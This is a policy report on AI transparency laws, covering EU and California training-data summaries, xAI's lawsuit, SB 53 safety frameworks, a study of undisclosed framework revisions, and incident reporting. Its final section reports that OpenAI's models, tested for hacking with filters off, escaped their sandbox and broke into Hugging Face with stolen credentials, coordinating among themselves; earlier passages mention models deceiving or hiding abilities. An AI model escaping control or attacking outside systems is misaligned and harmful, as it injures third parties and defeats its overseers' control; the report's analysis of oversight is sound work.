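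European summaries were slower to appear. Blankvoort and colleagues' exhaustive search had found only five by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. The duty already applied to new models, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July. The company completed its summary for GPT-6 Astra on 2 September, the day before the model went on the European market. This timing suggests the prospect of penalties mattered more than the duty itself.

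### One developer under both rules

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long. The table compares it with the company's California summary. A token is a word or part of a word, and Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages.

| | California summary, all systems | EU summary, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Trillions of tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens of text, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each of audio and video |
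| Public datasets | None named | Common Crawl named, others described |
| Web crawler | Not mentioned | GPTBot |
| Data from users | Used, with an opt-out | Used, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, with an opt-out |
| Synthetic data | Used | Made by GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed specialised models |
| Start of data collection | About 2018 | About March 2013, for crawled data |

The template produced more information and made gaps easier to see. One field is for the most relevant domain names that the developer crawled, but OpenAI listed only categories, such as "legal and government resources". On whether it had licensed data commercially from copyright owners, it ticked "other" rather than "yes" or "no". The California summary has no blank fields or odd answers that would alert a reader to such gaps.

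Readers can also check some details by comparing the two documents, as they can with the prices that both hospitals and insurers must publish. OpenAI gives 2018 as the start of its data collection in one summary and 2013 in the other. The earlier date may reflect pages that somebody else collected, such as old parts of Common Crawl, but OpenAI does not explain the difference.

The form still has weaknesses. Its highest range for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens", so a developer with 11 trillion and one with 100 trillion would tick the same box. Each developer also posts its summary on its own website, whereas the European Central Bank's loan reports go to a central body that checks them for gaps. Blankvoort and colleagues have tried to fill part of this role with 242 checks of a summary's quality, 46 of them on scraped data. Such a detailed checklist would be hard to apply to California's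 summaries, because each has a different structure.

### An author looking for a book

Shen and colleagues argue that training data rules fail in three ways. A "specification gap" exists when the required information is not enough to achieve the law's purpose. An "enforcement gap" exists when nobody makes sure that companies publish the information and that it is true. The third, which they call both an "outcome gap" and an "impact gap", exists when accurate information does not change what companies do.

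They examine the specification gap by matching each purpose with the least information that would serve it. For example, a novelist might want to know whether OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on a particular book.

The California summary confirms only that OpenAI's data may include copyrighted work. That is true of almost any large collection, because copyright protects a text from the moment someone writes it. The EU summary is slightly more useful, since the novelist could search Common Crawl for websites that carry the book. But OpenAI may have obtained a copy from one of the private datasets it does not name.

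Questioning the model would not establish whether a work was in its training data either. A model can have memorised a book without reproducing it on request, and it can produce a passage word for word that was never in its training data by combining fragments of other texts.

The novelist needs a way to submit a document and learn whether it is in the training data, which Shen and colleagues call a membership query. Neither law provides one. The table in their paper shows similar gaps for other purposes.

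| Purpose | Least information needed | Does either law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether the data include any personal information | A statement from the developer | Yes |
| Find out whether a particular book was used | Membership query | No |
| Check whether test questions were in the training data | Membership query | No |
| Judge whether the data fairly represent a population | A large random sample, or all the data | No |

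A membership query would be difficult to design. The developer would have to decide whether a single chapter, a translation or a close paraphrase counts as a match. A search for identical strings of words would miss translations and paraphrases. Only someone with access to the training data could confirm a negative answer.

The California Legislature has considered going further. Its *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), as introduced, would let copyright owners sue a developer for at least $1,000 per violation if the developer did not tell them which of their works it had used. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reports that OpenAI opposed any duty to tell copyright holders whether their works were in its training data. Authors who sue can sometimes get this information through the courts, and Shen and colleagues mention a ruling that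 let data owners inspect a developer's training data. But even proof that a developer used a book may not help its author if courts decide that training is fair use, a legal exception that allows some copying without permission.

### The comparison with food labels

Shen and colleagues find that weak enforcement makes American food labels a poor model for training data summaries, which advocates often describe as nutrition labels for AI. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested a random sample of products in 1994, 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which shares responsibility for food labels, later stopped doing random checks. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels.

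Consumers cannot sue under federal law over a false label, but competitors can. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola, alleging that one of Coca-Cola's drinks contained little of the pomegranate juice its label suggested. Regulators were investigating POM's own health claims at the time. The 1994 figure is old and covers only two vitamins, so it is weak evidence about the accuracy of food labels today, but it shows that a familiar, standardised label can be wrong on a large scale.

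Training data summaries are even harder to check than food labels. A laboratory can measure the sugar in a box of cereal, but no outsider can reliably work out from a finished model what its developer trained it on. Government agencies also have few AI experts, whereas food regulators employ many scientists.

California's law is even harder to enforce, because AB 2013 has no penalty clause and names no agency to enforce it. The attorney general can sue under the state's general unfair competition law for up to $2,500 per violation, while the EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. A company or individual can sue only if they lost money because the developer failed to disclose something, which is much harder to show than that the developer used their data. Popular AI reports that California's justice department has requested money to monitor and enforce the law.

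Naming its data sources precisely could cost a developer far more than withholding them, because it may give copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright lawsuit for $1.5 billion. Developers therefore have a strong reason to keep their summaries vague.

### Whether better summaries would change anything

Shen and colleagues doubt that customers could do much with the summaries even if both laws required detailed ones and were well enforced, because most developers train on as much of the web as they can. A customer who objects to the use of copyrighted books may find no capable model trained without them, just as diners in a town with only one restaurant can't use hygiene grades to choose a cleaner one.

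Companies may also respond in ways that legislators did not intend. After American law required food companies to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because declaring sesame unnecessarily is less likely to bring a penalty than omitting it. This left people with sesame allergies fewer products to choose from. Google and OpenAI have similarly stated that their training data "may" include copyrighted or personal material. This wording protects the companies whatever the data contain, and readers cannot use it to tell one model from another.

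Shen and colleagues recommend designing summaries for journalists, academics and non-profit groups who can interpret them for others. They also want a standard format and a single website where all developers file their summaries. The European Union has adopted the standard format but not the shared website.

Their case is strongest on specification, because anyone can compare what the laws require with what an author needs. The outcome gap is more of a prediction from other kinds of disclosure, since they wrote just as AB 2013 took effect and had no data on readers or on developers' later conduct. The paper also shares two authors with the transparency index, so the two sources are not fully independent.

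### xAI's challenge in court

xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued California on 29 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of AB 2013 as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company, now called SpaceXAI, nevertheless posted a limited summary the next day, according to PPC Land (2026).

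xAI makes three arguments:

- **Trade secrets.** The choice of datasets is valuable because rivals do not know it. Forcing a company to reveal it amounts to taking property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.
- **Free speech.** The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them.
- **Vagueness.** The law does not define "dataset" or "data point", and its list of twelve topics is not exhaustive, so a company cannot know when it has disclosed enough.

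On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described the industry in general without showing what was distinctive about its own data. He also noted that xAI used the word "dataset" in its complaint without apparent difficulty.

The free-speech argument came closest to succeeding. Its outcome depends largely on how strict a test the court applies. Few disclosure laws would survive "strict scrutiny", the test xAI wants. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people decide whether to use a product. He therefore applied an intermediate test, which requires the state to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no broader than necessary. He rejected xAI's claim that no consumer could learn anything useful from information about training data. But he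 wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility of prevailing", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026).

California's two main defences, that a high-level summary reveals no secrets and that it helps people compare products, are in tension. OpenAI's summary supports the first because it contains little that a rival could use, but it is much weaker support for the second because a customer can hardly use it either.

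The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend AB 2013 for xAI while the main case continues. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. According to Popular AI, one judge also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and AB 2013 remains in force.

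Some legal experts fear that a broad ruling for xAI would also threaten the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The climate case poses a narrower risk. Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026) explains that on 9 November the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but blocked, for now, the duties to report emissions from the rest of their supply chains and to assess their financial risks from climate change. A training data summary consists mostly of facts about a company's own conduct, like the emissions reports the court allowed. A developer's assessment of catastrophic risk involves more judgement and may be harder to defend as a purely factual disclosure.

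## Safety frameworks and model reports under California's frontier AI law

A training data summary describes what a developer has already done. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, also covers future conduct by requiring the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and then follow them. Each developer writes its own plan, and the state can fine it for not following that plan.

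### What developers must publish

SB 53 covers frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is classed as large if it and its affiliates together earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law, as AGORA reproduces it, requires three kinds of document.

| Document | Who writes it | Who receives it | When | Main contents |
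|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Reviewed at least once a year | How the developer decides that a model is dangerous, applies safeguards, approves a release, protects the model from theft and manages its own use of the model |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | The public | By the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Intended uses and restrictions; from large developers, also summaries of risk assessments and their results |
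| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models |

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A model that gave slightly harmful medical advice to millions of people would fall outside this definition.

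The internal-use summaries cover a gap in the transparency reports. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others, but it may use a powerful model in its own research long before then. The summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law, so customers and journalists cannot read them.

SB 53 lists topics that developers must cover but sets no standards for most of them. For example, a framework must describe the developer's approach to using outside assessors, but the developer need not hire any. A transparency report must state the extent of outsiders' involvement, and "none" would be acceptable. The law also provides no template. Developers may put the required information in a longer system card, the technical document that many already publish with a new model. A customer comparing two models therefore has to find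 the equivalent passages in two differently organised documents.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Unlike the American rules on secret chemical ingredients, SB 53 gives nobody a specific right to see what a company withholds.

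A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or file a required document, fails to report a serious safety incident, or breaks its own framework. The same penalty applies to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Only the state's attorney general can sue. For a company that barely qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a transparency report, but the law sets no penalty if they do not.

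### How a policy report became a law

In September 2024, the month he vetoed California's earlier frontier AI bill, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three experts from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to help the state find another approach. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, their group argued for a "trust but verify" approach, in which the state would require developers to disclose more and would establish independent ways to check what they disclose (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025).

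Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause severe harm, and developers hold much of the information that might settle the question. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend policies that generate evidence for later decisions. Citing the history of the internet, they also warn that early choices are hard to reverse, so they advise against waiting until harm has occurred.

Legislators had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the report was finished, and passed it that September. The findings at the start of the law credit the group and repeat several of its eight principles almost word for word. The report names whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as the three main tools for increasing transparency, but the corresponding sentence in the law omits third-party evaluations.

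In the rest of the law, California also adopted most of the "trust" half of the group's approach and less of the "verify" half. The law protects whistleblowers and sets up incident reporting, as the group recommended. It omits the safe harbour the group suggested for outside evaluators, which would protect them from legal action when they test a company's model.

### Capable models below the threshold

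Bommasani and colleagues accepted that a compute-based threshold would be imperfect and advised the state to be ready to replace it. Evidence soon supported that advice. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability.

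The statement matters for SB 53 only if Anthropic counts operations as the law does. The law adds the operations used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification to those used in the original training run. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, now greatly affects what models can do. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model is a frontier model, although the original run alone was below the threshold.

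Anthropic's count appears to include both stages. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed this on social media. The law is less clear about computing used outside the model's own training. For example, it does not specify whether the computing used by a very large model to generate training material for a smaller one counts towards the smaller model's total.

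Anthropic may still be a frontier developer, because training one model above the threshold is enough and "most" allows exceptions. A commenter on the LessWrong post thinks Anthropic's largest models probably exceed 10^26. But SB 53's duties for individual models apply only above that threshold, so the law requires no transparency report for a Claude model trained with less compute, however capable the model is. It encourages incident reports on such models but does not require them.

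*Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that McCandlish also warned that the threshold alone can miss capable models and had left an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside the rules. Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to bring more of Anthropic's models under the rules than most rivals', because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. A lower threshold would help for a while, but further gains in efficiency would let capable models fall below it too.

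The disclosure also shows that outsiders can badly misjudge which models the law covers, because developers usually keep secret how much computing they use for training, for competitive reasons. The LessWrong commenter had estimated that Anthropic used about 3 × 10^26 operations for its Opus 4 models, three times the threshold, but now thinks several of them fell below it. Anyone who relied on the old estimate would have concluded that SB 53 required reports on those models.

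California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider whether people outside the company could verify that a model is covered. The department can only advise the Legislature, so changing the definitions would require a new law.

### Commitments that change without notice

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its framework, but the developer can rewrite the framework. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not have to list what it changed.

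In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much of this rewriting a reader could detect from developers' own explanations. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, except for three versions that could no longer be retrieved. The collection has 43 framework files and 9 related documents. Seven developers had published at least two numbered or dated versions, and Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions commitment by commitment.

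A commitment, for this purpose, is any statement that the developer will, aims to or may do something. A change to one is material if it alters the scope, the threshold, who acts, how firm the promise is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a test result. Zhu then read the developer's account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, and put each material change in one of three groups:

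- **Announced:** the account tells a reader that this commitment, or an identifiable group including it, changed in this direction.
- **Partly announced:** the account names the commitment or the group, but omits the direction or the substance of the change.
- **Silent:** the account does not identify the change at all.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify. Zhu calculates it in two ways:

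Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

For example, Zhu found 86 material changes in Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy from version 2.2 to 3.0. Anthropic announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as undisclosed, is 67% (58 of 86), and the lenient rate, which does not, is 31% (27 of 86). Anthropic's account of the revision ran to more than 14,000 words but was still incomplete. Anthropic explained that it was giving up its promise to pause development unilaterally, but did not mention that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

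Across all eight revisions for which the developer published an account, 252 of 392 material changes were unannounced or only partly announced, a strict rate of 64%. The lenient rate was 30% (118 changes).

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
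| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

The other four pairs belong to xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions. One revision, in June 2026, contained 44 material changes. In one of these, xAI removed a numerical limit on how often a model may give dishonest answers in a test and substituted a general description of acceptable risk. SB 53 was in force by then, but whether xAI broke it depends on whether the company is a large frontier developer and whether the revision was a "material modification", a term the law does not define.

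When developers changed existing commitments, they mostly loosened them. Zhu classified 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments in the twelve pairs, or 75%, as weakening a commitment, removing it or moving it to another document. The 230 include changes that weakened a commitment in some ways and strengthened it in others, but the share is still 70% without them. The figures exclude 173 new commitments, which together with the strengthened ones slightly outnumber the 230. A simple count cannot show whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because it gives a new promise to hold a meeting the same weight as an old promise to stop training.

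Weakenings were also harder to detect than strengthenings, because developers were less likely to make clear what had changed. Under the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient measure, which counts a mention of the general area as disclosure, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhu does not infer that developers meant to hide anything, since the staff who write changelogs may be keener to describe new features.

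The best remedy in the study is a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Anthropic published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for the large one described above. For one small revision, Zhu found that the redline showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries left two of them wholly or partly unexplained. Because readers can't tell from a redline which edits matter, Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change and its direction.

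SB 53's requirement to justify changes does not seem to have had the same effect as such a list. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% for the five after. Eight revisions are far too few to show that the law made no difference, but they show no sign of improvement.

### How far to trust the count

A Claude model did much of the first classification, which covered 710 rows of commitments. Zhu wrote the rules and gave the model both versions of each framework and the developer's account. Zhu then checked 244 rows individually and a sample of 45 from the rest, which produced one correction. In three repeat runs, the model disagreed with some of Zhu's decisions. Zhu re-examined all 249 disputed rows, had fresh copies of the model classify them again without seeing the earlier answers, and settled the remaining disagreements.

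This process reduced the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, but it reduced the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, because many changes moved from "silent" to "partly announced". The strict rate is therefore more robust than the lenient rate, which depends on how specific a changelog sentence must be to count as mentioning a change.

Two other Claude models classified a sample of 50 commitments. Their classifications closely matched Zhu's on which changes were material. On whether developers had announced the changes, agreement was 0.59 and 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partly announced, and the two models' strict rates for the sample, 52% and 55%, were close to Zhu's 58%.

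Zhu was the only person who classified the changes, and models from one family may share the same mistakes. The company that makes the models is also one of those under study. But Zhu has released the documents and every classification, so readers can check them. When Zhu counted sections of a framework instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. A cautious reading is that developers' accounts leave somewhere between half and two-thirds of material changes unclear.

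The study shows what a skilled intermediary can do with published frameworks and a language model, but it also depended on fourteen files from the Internet Archive. Anthropic had withdrawn three earlier versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document whose wording on revisions closely follows SB 53. Readers can see Anthropic's list of changes to that document but can't check the list against the old texts. SB 53 requires developers to publish any modified framework but not to keep the previous one online.

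### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, meaning it might help people cause significant harm by hacking. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, used that rating to accuse OpenAI of breaking the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

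OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to keep models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project compared the framework with OpenAI's conduct and argued that the company had released a high-risk model without these safeguards. If so, OpenAI had broken its own framework, which SB 53 forbids.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and pointed to a clarification in the safety report published with the model. According to that report, the safeguards are necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

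Critics disputed both parts of the defence. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any doubtful wording before releasing the model. It also questioned whether the company could show that the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks independently. OpenAI accepted that it had no definitive test for autonomy.

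When Nolan's article appeared on 10 February, the complaint had produced no official finding. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and the Midas Project cannot itself sue under SB 53.

In this episode, the published framework worked as intended up to a point. Within days of a release, someone had compared it with a second document and identified a specific possible breach. OpenAI had to explain its reasoning in public, and anyone can now judge its next high-risk release against the stricter or the looser reading of the framework. But the dispute depended on the model's autonomy, which OpenAI could only estimate and outsiders could not establish. The Midas Project could question OpenAI's conclusion but could not repeat its internal assessment.

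A developer might prefer vague promises because SB 53 lets it choose the wording of its framework, and a clearer framework makes a breach easier to prove. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described the law's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and follow it. Zhu found that developers repeatedly removed numbers from their commitments about danger thresholds. Google DeepMind, for example, removed "e.g. 2x" from its description of how much a model would have to speed up AI research to count as dangerous. It did so before SB 53 took effect, so the law may not have caused the change, but it gives developers little reason to put such numbers back.

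### Who can check a developer's claims

The attorney general could investigate a dispute like this one, but needs people who understand the evidence. The Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, which receives the confidential summaries, needs them too. SB 53 requires the office to set up a secure way to file the summaries and to limit who can read them. The law does not expressly authorize the office to test a model, visit a developer or demand the data behind a summary.

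In a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step, but write that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", the experts and organisations able to do the checking. Over a year after the law passed, they still treat basic questions as open, including how detailed a framework should be and which companies the law should cover.

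The careers of the Carnegie report's contributors show how strong the competition for such experts is. By the time the report appeared, one member of the writing group had joined the Office of Emergency Services, another had joined Anthropic, and an adviser had joined OpenAI. Singer was also a lead writer of the 2025 report that inspired the law, so the Carnegie report is better read as advice from supporters of the approach than as an independent evaluation.

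Employees may be best placed to check developers' claims for now. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage serious safety risks if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, to the attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. In a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, such an employee might know whether the company's experts really agreed that the model lacked autonomy.

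Outside auditors are another possibility. They can see evidence that the public can't, but the developer may limit what they publish. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR, a non-profit evaluator, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and used it on most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

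METR was still free to publish its main conclusions about risk. It had also secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore know that an outsider saw the missing evidence, which SB 53 does not guarantee when a developer redacts. But they have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence could be read in several ways. Anthropic also agreed to the study voluntarily, and a developer with more to hide could refuse.

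Making audits compulsory would deal with refusals, and Illinois has already chosen to do so. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a federal requirement. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he proposed in November 2026 that government agencies or licensed independent organisations should test and audit models, and that a regulator should be able to block a dangerous release. He also wants independent experts to work inside companies with the same access as employees. Such access would have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because the relevant evidence was inside OpenAI.

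### Whether developers behave differently

There is reasonable evidence that SB 53 has affected what developers publish. Anthropic issued its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025 and xAI issued a revised framework on 30 December, both shortly before the law took effect. But the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, so the existence of a framework is poor evidence of the law's influence. Some reports also go beyond what the law requires. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives safety scores from the system cards of four recent Claude models, including the small Haiku 5.5. Most of the year's Claude models were below the law's threshold, so the law probably did not require Anthropic to report on all four.

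There is much less evidence that developers have changed how they build or release models. No study has yet shown that a developer delayed a release, ran an extra test or added a safeguard because of SB 53. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, and moved dozens of engineers to safety, security and compliance work. However, Amodei attributed these changes to the company's decision to require a higher standard of safety before training, not to a disclosure duty.

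One change does seem connected to regulation, but it weakened a commitment. In its first framework, Microsoft promised to discuss possible improvements to the framework every six months. In the 2026 version, it promises to do so at least every twelve months, and the changelog attributes the new timing to "regulatory obligations". SB 53 requires a review at least once a year, and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers sets a similar interval. Microsoft appears to have relaxed its voluntary promise because the legal minimum was less strict.

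The internal-use summaries may eventually provide better evidence. A series of them could show whether a developer had begun assessing models before using them in its own research, or had restricted their use after a worrying result. But under SB 53, only officials with a specific need to know can see the summaries, and the state does not have to publish even an anonymised account of them.

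## Incident reports and the Hugging Face intrusion

An incident report describes what happened when something went wrong, while a safety framework sets out how a developer plans to prevent a disaster. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services, which also receives their confidential internal-use summaries. In July 2026, less than seven months after the law took effect, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test, though the law apparently did not require it to report the intrusion to anyone.

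### What happened

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July it announced that an automated attacker had entered its systems and carried out more than 17,000 actions within hours. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to one of OpenAI's tests.

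OpenAI then disclosed that its models were responsible. It had been measuring how well they could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models got out of their isolated test environment, reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. Bloomberg counted three models, while other reports mention two. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company.

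### The definition applied to the facts

The text of SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require actual harm.

| Kind of incident | What happened in July | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, changes or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), resulting in death or bodily injury | The models entered Hugging Face's systems, but there were no reports of injuries | No |
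| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | The models carried out a cyberattack and escaped OpenAI's control, but there were no reports of damage on a catastrophic scale | No |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there were no reports of injuries | No |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour | The models got around OpenAI's controls, but perhaps not by deception | Doubtful |

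For the second kind, the models' conduct fits the law's description of a catastrophic risk in two ways, since they attacked another company without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the incident lacks the required scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage to property. Property includes intangible property such as data, so a large enough theft of data might qualify. The threshold is still very high for a company of this size. Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to Singh in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

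*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that part of the harm requirement was added shortly before the law passed, when amendments put the words "death or bodily injury" into the provisions on model weights and loss of control. Without those words, OpenAI's loss of control might have been enough to trigger the duty to report.

The fourth kind does not require harm, so it is the most likely to apply. The law excludes only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, although KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The intrusion also arguably showed increased catastrophic risk, because the models chose and attacked an outside target unaided. The main doubt is whether they used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI, since public accounts mostly describe them exploiting technical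 weaknesses. OpenAI staff later revealed that the models had also coordinated with one another through message boards, but that is not necessarily deception.

Press reports that the intrusion fell outside the reporting duty are therefore probably right, mainly because it did too little harm and may not have involved deception, rather than because it happened during a test. Outsiders cannot check whether the models were above the law's computing threshold. If the models were below it, the duty would not have applied at all, but even a model far above it could have done the same thing without clearly triggering the duty.

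One of the models was unreleased, but this doesn't affect the duty to report, which covers any incident involving a developer's frontier models. The state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use.

### What a report to the state would have revealed

If the duty had applied, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. Developers have 24 hours to warn the police or another suitable authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The ordinary report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and say whether the incident involved internal use.

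The public would not have seen this report, because California's public records law does not apply to it. The office or the Attorney General may pass it to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 2027 the office must produce an anonymised, aggregated account each year of the incidents it has reviewed. SB 53 does not require a developer to tell the victim. KQED contrasts this with California's data breach law, which requires hacked companies to reveal that they have lost people's data.

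The public therefore learned more from OpenAI's voluntary account than it would have from a mandatory report. But a confidential report can include technical details that would help other attackers if published, and officials can act on it before the developer is ready to publish. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, so some officials may have known more than the public did.

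### Disclosures and investigations that followed

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the searches behind these disclosures found incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

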